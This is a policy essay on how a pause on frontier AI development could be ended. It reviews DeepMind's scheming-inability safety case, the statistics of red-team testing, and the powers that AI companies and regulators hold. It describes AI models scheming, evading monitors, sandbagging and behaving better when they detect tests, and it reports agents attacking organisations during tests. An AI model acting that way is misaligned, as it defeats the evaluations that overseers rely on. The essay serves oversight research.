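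This structure can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the reviewer can be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. But the doubts may not be independent, because a model that deliberately failed both sets of tests would make both conclusions wrong. In that case, the reviewer's confidence might be no higher than 80%.

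DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to find a chance to do something forbidden, do it and remove the traces. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini did badly on both, and it failed most of the situational-awareness tests. DeepMind also listed objections to its own case. A model might hack so well that it needs little stealth, act faster than its overseers, or deliberately underperform (*sandbagging*).

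*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests were versions of one task, in which the model must notice that it cannot finish its work without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests rather than eleven. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A third test was slight evidence against it, because models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

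The tests also examined the model mostly by itself. In real use, a model has tools, a memory and instructions, which could supply some of the awareness it seemed to lack. For example, an employee might paste in a document that describes where the model is running.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also did not define "internal deployment", which could mean use by one laboratory or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

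The first half of the argument compared models with people. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These examples weaken DeepMind's argument less than they seem to, because both were accidents and Knight's losses fall below the reviewers' own threshold. They refute the claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but they provide little evidence about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need.

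The reviewers concluded that the evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They judged the case as if DeepMind had relied on it to deploy the model, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had. They also praised the case as unusually explicit compared with other companies' justifications.

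The review timetable may be the most awkward finding for anyone designing a hold. One round of review took six people about a day a week for three months, and DeepMind meant its case to cover Gemini's "immediate successors" for four months. At that pace, officials would have about a month to act on a review before the case expired.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a model fails each trial with unknown probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the model passes every trial, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* for which that chance is below 5%. When *p* is small, this rules out failure rates above about 3/*n*.

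Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 2,995 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The DeepMind reviewers note that when a system could cause severe harm, engineers often demand a failure probability of around one in a billion. Supporting that claim would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

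Current tests are far smaller. Kaur examined eight widely used sets of test questions, the largest of which had 2,100. One popular set has 520, so a perfect score on it shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 174. A model that failed once in every 1,000 attempts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time.

Developers could run many more trials than this. If each trial took an hour, 10,000 copies of a model could finish 3 million in under two weeks. But the 3/*n* rule requires independent trials, and testers tend to write many versions of the same question. Kaur shows how to correct for this. If the questions come in families of 25 and the answers within a family are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), 3,000 questions count as about 880 independent ones, and the limit they support rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

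The trials must also resemble real use. A test with no failures limits the likely failure rate only for the kinds of situation it covers, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links them to others. Kaur compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the test questions were over three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. That comparison covered ordinary users, and a test meant to imitate attackers may reasonably look different. Nobody has a sample of situations in which a superhuman model could seize power, so testers cannot check whether their tests for that danger resemble the real thing.

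A skilled attack on a model can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine questions. Suppose a team of testers can get dangerous behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the team finds nothing, that result is nine times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary questions to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If three independent teams all found nothing, that would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 729.

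It is hard to know that the team would succeed 90% of the time. Testers have to measure their success rate on a model that they already know is dangerous, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a measurement. An exit condition could require one. Researchers can train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether the testers catch it, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

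### When a model suspects a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests and cut pollution during them. The cars would have passed another thousand tests in the same laboratory. The 3/*n* rule fails for the same reason if an AI model behaves better when it suspects a test.

Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Detecting signs of a test does not always change a model's behavior, but it makes a clean test record harder to interpret.

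Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects signs of a test and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it detects them in 96% of 3,000 trials, only the other 120 can reveal the misbehavior. There is about a 30% chance that none of those 120 shows a failure. Counting all 3,000 trials, the testers would then report a failure rate below 0.1%, though the real rate in use could be 1%. If they knew which 120 trials counted, they could claim only that the rate was below 2.5%. They may not know, since a model can detect signs of a test without its written output showing it.

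Test awareness also limits what any amount of testing can prove. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a 5% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the entire testing programme and behave well throughout. Even if the model passes every test, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 1.2%. More tests cannot reduce this further, because the remaining risk is that the model is dangerous and recognises every test. Kaur argues more generally that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, running many different tests adds much less information than it seems to.

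To get below that limit, developers need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model. They could study records of real work or look inside the model for signs that it is hiding something. DeepMind's case used neither method to rule out sandbagging, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are still too immature to settle the question alone.

### Evidence about a model nobody has built

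Even perfect tests of today's models could not fully establish that development is safe to resume, because the decision to end a hold concerns a model that the developer has not trained yet. Officials have to extrapolate from weaker models.

DeepMind's four-month allowance for successors was a small extrapolation, but the reviewers still objected that it wasn't tied to anything measurable. They noted that DeepMind's engineers would spend those months improving planning, creativity and the ability to understand what people are thinking. Customers want these abilities, but they would also be useful to a scheming model. A case like this needs to state which results would invalidate it.

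A falling rate of misbehaviour in tests can mislead. Suppose three successive models misbehave in 4%, 2% and 1% of tests. Extending the trend gives 0.5% for the next model, but the figures would look the same if each model were simply better than the last at recognising tests. Researchers could check whether misbehaviour had also fallen in real use, where models have less reason to suspect a test, but they would have no records of real use for a model above the capability ceiling.

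Some problems may not appear in weaker models or short tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period before a company uses a new model internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. One reason for lengthening it is that more capable models develop faults that take longer to surface, for example when many copies work together or when a model keeps a memory over a long task. A fixed wait has the advantage that nobody has to judge an argument that the model is safe. But the proposal lets the developer keep training the model during the wait, so it offers little protection if training itself is dangerous.

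A regulator could shorten the extrapolation by allowing only a modest increase in capability before the next round of tests. But ten such steps, with a three-month review after each, would add two and a half years. A small increase in computing power also does not guarantee a small increase in every ability.

Before training starts, there is no model to test, so the best available evidence may be about the developer. The company can show how it will protect the model from theft, which results during training would make it stop, and whether its monitors caught the faults that testers planted in earlier models. The DeepMind reviewers note that regulators in aviation and nuclear power never rely on product tests alone.

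AISI recently restarted some of its own work on this basis. It had paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents took action against real people during one of them, and it named three changes to make before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a redesign of the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made all three within months, by October, and could resume most testing. The conditions were clear and did not require proof that the agents had become trustworthy. They were reasonable for agents that had done harm through internet access AISI had given them, but they would not be enough for a model that could break out of a well-secured test environment.

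### Westover's case against relying on safety cases

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Westover rejects safety cases as the way to pace AI now. Westover's main fear is that, with evidence this weak, reviewers might approve models they should refuse.

Westover compares companies that keep developing AI until an auditor finds a safety case unconvincing to a driver who heads for a cliff and plans to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also argues that it would be a mistake to rely only on a test of whether deploying a model would directly cause harm, even if the test were perfect. Someone could steal the model, or the method for making it, before the company deployed anything. Other countries would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. And companies would have a reason to avoid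 tests that might catch their models behaving badly.

A capability hold avoids the braking problem because development above the ceiling has already stopped. The danger of theft remains, so a case for resuming should cover the company's security as well as its model.

Westover's other argument applies fully to a hold. Because no one knows what a compelling safety case for a dangerous model would look like, he expects the cases to be complicated and reviewers to judge them without clear principles. Reviewers might favour some companies over others. The assessments might also produce no strong evidence of danger even when the danger was high, and with so much pressure to continue, the companies would get approval.

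Other regulators' decisions partly support him. At Davis-Besse, officials suspected the reactor was cracked but let it run because they felt they needed proof. But Frances Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide when its maker's evidence was weak, and Japan's nuclear authority refused to approve the Tsuruga 2 reactor because its owner had not ruled out an active fault. In the last two cases, officials could say what evidence was missing. AI reviewers can sometimes do the same, as the DeepMind review shows, but they cannot yet say what evidence would be enough.

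There are still good reasons to require safety cases. Westover wants an immediate slowdown, followed if possible by an international ban until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Someone would have to decide when that science was good enough, and would need a developer to set out its claims, its evidence and the objections. His criticism is therefore stronger against using safety cases to decide when to stop development than against using them to decide when to resume it.

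A written case is also easier to criticise than a simple announcement that a model is safe. Outsiders could discover that DeepMind's eleven tests were closer to three because the company had published its reasoning and its tests.

Amodei offers another reason, though he is not writing about safety cases in particular. He argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. If he is right, making developers justify those choices could lower the risk as well as measure it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals for legislation, which include risk assessments, testing and audits, as well as a speed limit. Combining them makes sense because a speed limit still works if an auditor is too lenient.

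Reviewers could still approve a case that nobody properly understands, especially if an AI system wrote it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker should have to show that they understand the case. They would explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and list whatever they did not understand. The researchers have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. Such a test would make it harder for an official to claim later that the risks had been unclear, though it would not give them the courage to refuse.

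### What this means for the burden of proof

If developers must prove safety and nobody can write a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, the hold will continue until somebody can. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI, and he thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. If regulators had to prove danger instead, the hold would end almost at once, because they would know too little to prove it. Westover's argument is therefore a reason to put the burden on developers, but also to doubt that officials would enforce it for long.

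An impossible standard makes weak enforcement more likely. If a law requires evidence that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, and no test can provide it, a company will invent a number and an official under pressure may accept it. Under Kaur's more honest approach, an official who thinks approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is safe, should ask for evidence that improves those odds by a factor of 100. Testing may not be able to provide evidence that strong when the harm is rare or the model may recognise the tests.

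Drafters could require developers to prove only what evidence can settle and make officials responsible for judging the remaining risk. For example, a developer could have to show that its safeguards stop at least 99% of escape attempts by a model that outsiders have trained to escape, which would take about 300 independent attempts, all of them stopped. It could also have to answer every objection reviewers raised, and any unanswered objection would be enough for a refusal. The official who ended the hold would then have to state in writing how much risk remained and why it was worth taking.

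## Could AI developers decide for themselves?

At present, the chief executive of the company that built the model usually decides whether a remaining risk is worth taking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for such decisions. If governments left a capability hold to the developers, these frameworks would be the only procedure for ending it.

### Who signs at each company

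Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and development may go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust that elects most of the directors.

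The board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This exception is sensible because a company in a race will find that argument easy to believe.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the published report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge it. The trust can ask for a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop the company from going ahead.

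OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach. Under it, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee seems to use its authority, since its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk v. Altman trial that it had delayed model releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

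A developer can change who carries out a framework without changing its text. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, internal councils review the safety case for a model that reaches a "critical capability level". The company can put deployment or further development on hold until it has adequate protections, and no outside body has a veto.

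None of the three companies has published a precise test for restarting paused work. Anthropic comes closest, with two promises about models that cross its automation threshold. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

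If Anthropic paused while in the lead, the pause could therefore end because a rival had caught up, even if nothing had become safer. Both promises will also rarely apply. One depends on a clear lead, which is unlikely because, as Amodei writes, the US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the other.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for models with what it calls "Critical" capability. But it expects to update its framework before it builds such a model, so it has not yet settled the conditions for ending a hold on its most dangerous models.

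The companies also decide whether they have reached their own thresholds. Anthropic's automation threshold is met if, for example, AI progress doubles in speed compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the change. METR used a narrower measure and a different baseline, so its estimate does not show that Anthropic has reached the threshold. But it is close enough that reasonable people could disagree, and Anthropic's executives would decide.

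### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the promise weakened. The original version had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. Version 2, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

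Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. But some stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

The main reason it gave was that the danger depends on every developer. If one company stops to add safeguards and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund report a further reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

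Events that month make this incentive plausible. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model. Anthropic conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

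Anthropic had changed its criteria at a convenient moment before. On 14 May 2025, it dropped the requirement that its next security standard stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Its explanation was reasonable, since the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users rather than from a few disloyal employees. But an outside body would have been better placed to judge that explanation than the company that had to meet the standard.

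Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, then warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow. That is a fair defence of the company, but also a strong argument against letting developers write the exit conditions for a hold. Anthropic's conditions lasted less than two and a half years, and the company gave them up because of competition, a pressure that any hold would have to withstand.

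In the same policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties, rather than the developers themselves, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

### What developers know and what they stand to lose

Developers can examine a model during training, long before most outsiders see it. They have the logs, they know how they trained it, and they can stop a training run without a hearing. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release of the first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe. Drug companies can also move faster than their regulator. Two days before the FDA imposed its hold, Intellia announced that it had stopped dosing patients.

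These advantages mostly help in deciding to stop. A restart is less urgent, and a developer can give its evidence to outside reviewers, as reactor operators do. A slow review would delay the restart, but a mistaken restart could do far more harm.

Commercial pressure distorts the decision even if the executives are honest. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, and a six-week delay would cost it $10 billion. If the company counts only its own losses, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. If the catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm in total, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay for society as a whole. The company would therefore resume too early whenever the delay would cut the chance by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points.

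Amodei argues that competition can also encourage caution. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that burden a company much less than losing good researchers would, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to stop training for a year.

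Developers also control what outsiders learn. Anthropic's risk reports and model descriptions run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September, while explaining why he wants embedded evaluators, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier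 to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and will also decide when to end it. According to Ortutay, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph of the essay that announces the delay. It includes a call for a "higher standard of alignment and security" but no measurement that would show whether Anthropic had reached it.

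One reader of that post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from the normal gap between two training runs, since a company might use its computers for later stages of training during that gap anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would blow the whistle.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The two views are compatible, because starting a training run late can reduce a company's lead but does little to slow progress if the company's other research continues.

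Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay. The company had been listed for only eleven days, and its price could have risen for other reasons. Investors might also react very differently to a hold with no end date.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company that judges its own safety needs employees who are willing to object. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

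The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. An AI company has good reasons to protect its secrets, such as preventing the theft of a model. But the managers who decide what counts as sensitive may also want work to resume, and they can dismiss the people best placed to object. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches of its policy, and a board member can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. These are good rules, but Anthropic's board can change them.

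Knowledge inside a company is also useless if its leaders ignore it. Basu mentions a New York Times report from September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from staff months before the company's agents broke into other organisations' computers. If that report is accurate, OpenAI had the information it needed, but no one had both a reason to act on the warnings and the power to do so.

### The White House accord

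The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would partly separate the people who check a model from the people who build it. Mascellino describes its four layers. A company's controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems. Internal staff and an outside auditor or evaluator check whether the controls work. They report to an independent board committee, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems.

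The highest authority under the accord is therefore a group of the company's own directors. The delays Kolter described suggest that this is better than relying on the chief executive alone. But directors usually have a duty to protect the company's interests, and they depend on its managers for much of their information.

The auditors might not help with a restart either. They would assess whether a company's controls are working, and a company could have excellent controls for its present model without knowing whether it could control a stronger one.

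No regulator can punish a company for breaking the accord. Public promises can still have some legal force, because investors in a listed company such as Anthropic can sue if it misleads them about its business. But they would have to show that they had lost money, and ending a safety pause early might well make them money. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

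### Pausing together

The companies also agreed under the accord to meet regularly and set safety standards. They could use these meetings to arrange a joint pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how this might work.

Under their scheme, testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers are told the result and stop training and deploying their own similar models. The developer that found the problem then investigates it and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once the models reach a safety threshold. A capability hold would stop work earlier, before anyone had built the dangerous model.

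Alaga and Schuett suggest that resuming after a pause should be harder than avoiding one. For example, a model might trigger a pause by completing 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, but developers could resume only if it completed fewer than 5% of a wider and harder set. The gap would stop companies from making a small adjustment, repeating the same test and carrying on. They leave the actual thresholds open and expect that whoever decides will need discretion.

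They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has that discretion.

| Version | Who checks that developers have paused | Who decides when they may resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself | A developer can ignore public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | It may break competition law, and a developer can pay the penalty and continue |
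| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | It probably needs a new law |

Voluntary pausing could penalise a company for honestly reporting a danger. Alaga and Schuett expect other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed does. If each company decides for itself, the one that reported the danger may still be fixing it while its rivals return to work. A shared decision would avoid this, but competitors would have to agree on when to restrict their output.

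American courts are suspicious of such agreements, even when the companies say they are protecting the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. Courts have good reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case. AI companies could likewise use a safety pause to protect their profits or shut out a new competitor.

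Encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect developers from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not excuse price-fixing. Alaga and Schuett think developers might avoid the problem by signing separate contracts with an auditor or an industry body, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Separate contracts are not always enough, since courts found that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers even though each publisher had signed its own agreement with Apple. An exemption from Congress, limited to safety pauses and supervised by a public body, would be more secure.

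Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it is useful and fairly realistic. It would also take the decision to resume away from the developers. The voluntary version, which is closest to how the companies operate today, is their least favourite, and they would accept it only as a temporary measure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers help certify their own aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer has more engineers than the regulator and knows the aircraft better, and flying became very safe under this system.

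The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing. The aircraft had a new flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this, and the agency let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

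In October 2018, MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading, and a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

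The FAA, not Boeing, decided when the 737 MAX could return to service. In November 2019, it took back the job of issuing a safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. Boeing kept predicting an early return. In December, FAA head Steve Dickson told Boeing's chief executive that the timetable was unrealistic and that the company seemed to be pressing the agency to hurry. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could not repeatedly override the pilots, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

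Foreign regulators had usually followed the FAA's lead, but several now did their own reviews. Brazil cleared the aircraft a week after the FAA. Canada and the European Union did so in January 2021, and Canada added a procedure for silencing a false stall warning that could distract the crew. China issued its conditions in December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The separate reviews made it harder for one captured regulator to approve a bad fix. But politics could also influence the reviews, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time.

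Separate national decisions would protect people less well from AI than from unsafe aircraft. China could ban the 737 MAX from its airspace whatever the FAA decided, but no country can keep out the effects of a model that escapes during training somewhere else.

The FAA eventually restored delegation to Boeing in small steps. In September 2025, it let the company issue some of the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft again, with the two alternating weeks. The FAA could take the work back and return it gradually because it had its own inspectors and the legal power to ground an aircraft. No US agency has a comparable power over the training of AI models.

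## Could national safety institutes and independent evaluators decide?

Several governments have offices that test frontier models, and a few private evaluators do similar work. Most of them can only report what they find. The European Commission can order a company to take a model off the market, but it is doubtful whether it has power over training, the stage that a capability hold would restrict.

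### Who can test and who can forbid

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology ministry. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, which probably made it the strongest public team of its kind. Developers let it test models before release, but no law requires them to, and the institute cannot delay a release. Ministers can also redirect its work, as they did in February 2025, when they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and told it to focus on crime and national security.

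The American equivalent is part of the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, also voluntarily. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). ABC News called the division "tiny" and reported that by November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

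The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on other matters. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to the most powerful ones, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can hire outside experts to evaluate it. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it.

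| Body | Access to models | What it can forbid | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Nothing | A government ministry |
| US CAISSI | Voluntary | Nothing | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | The Commission can compel it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | The Commission |

Even in Europe, a company does not need the Commission's approval before it sells a general-purpose model. The Commission can demand safety measures only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale risk. The burden of proof is therefore on the regulator, and the model stays on sale if the evaluation is inconclusive.

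*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how testing could develop into licensing. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a safety case for it, and eventually need a regulator's approval, as they do for rocket launches. The regulator would refuse if it could not be assured that the risk was low enough. Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

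By that stage an institute would have years of experience with the models. But companies may tell less to a tester that can refuse them permission than to one that only gives advice. So a government that let its institute refuse permission would need to give it the power to demand evidence at the same time.

### The first European cases

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it asked OpenAI for information about a break-in that summer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and asked Anthropic about agents that had attacked three organisations during tests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

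The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

The two companies have a plausible defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers quickly disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Act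 gives some support to this view, because it requires companies that sell the most powerful models to assess risks from "development" as well as from sale and use.

If the companies win that argument, the Commission could act against a developer that sells a dangerous model in Europe but not against a developer that trains such a model and keeps it for internal use. EU legislators would then have to change the law before the Commission could enforce a hold.

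The fines may also be too small to deter a company. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more. A company with sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, and it might prefer the fine to a long delay. Losing European customers would be a stronger deterrent, though perhaps not for a company that thought it was a few months from superintelligence.

### Evaluators inside the company

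Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could escape inside the company or corrupt its successor months before release, and testing the finished model reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover everything it runs.

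In September, Anthropic committed to using *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei said they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six now have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools.

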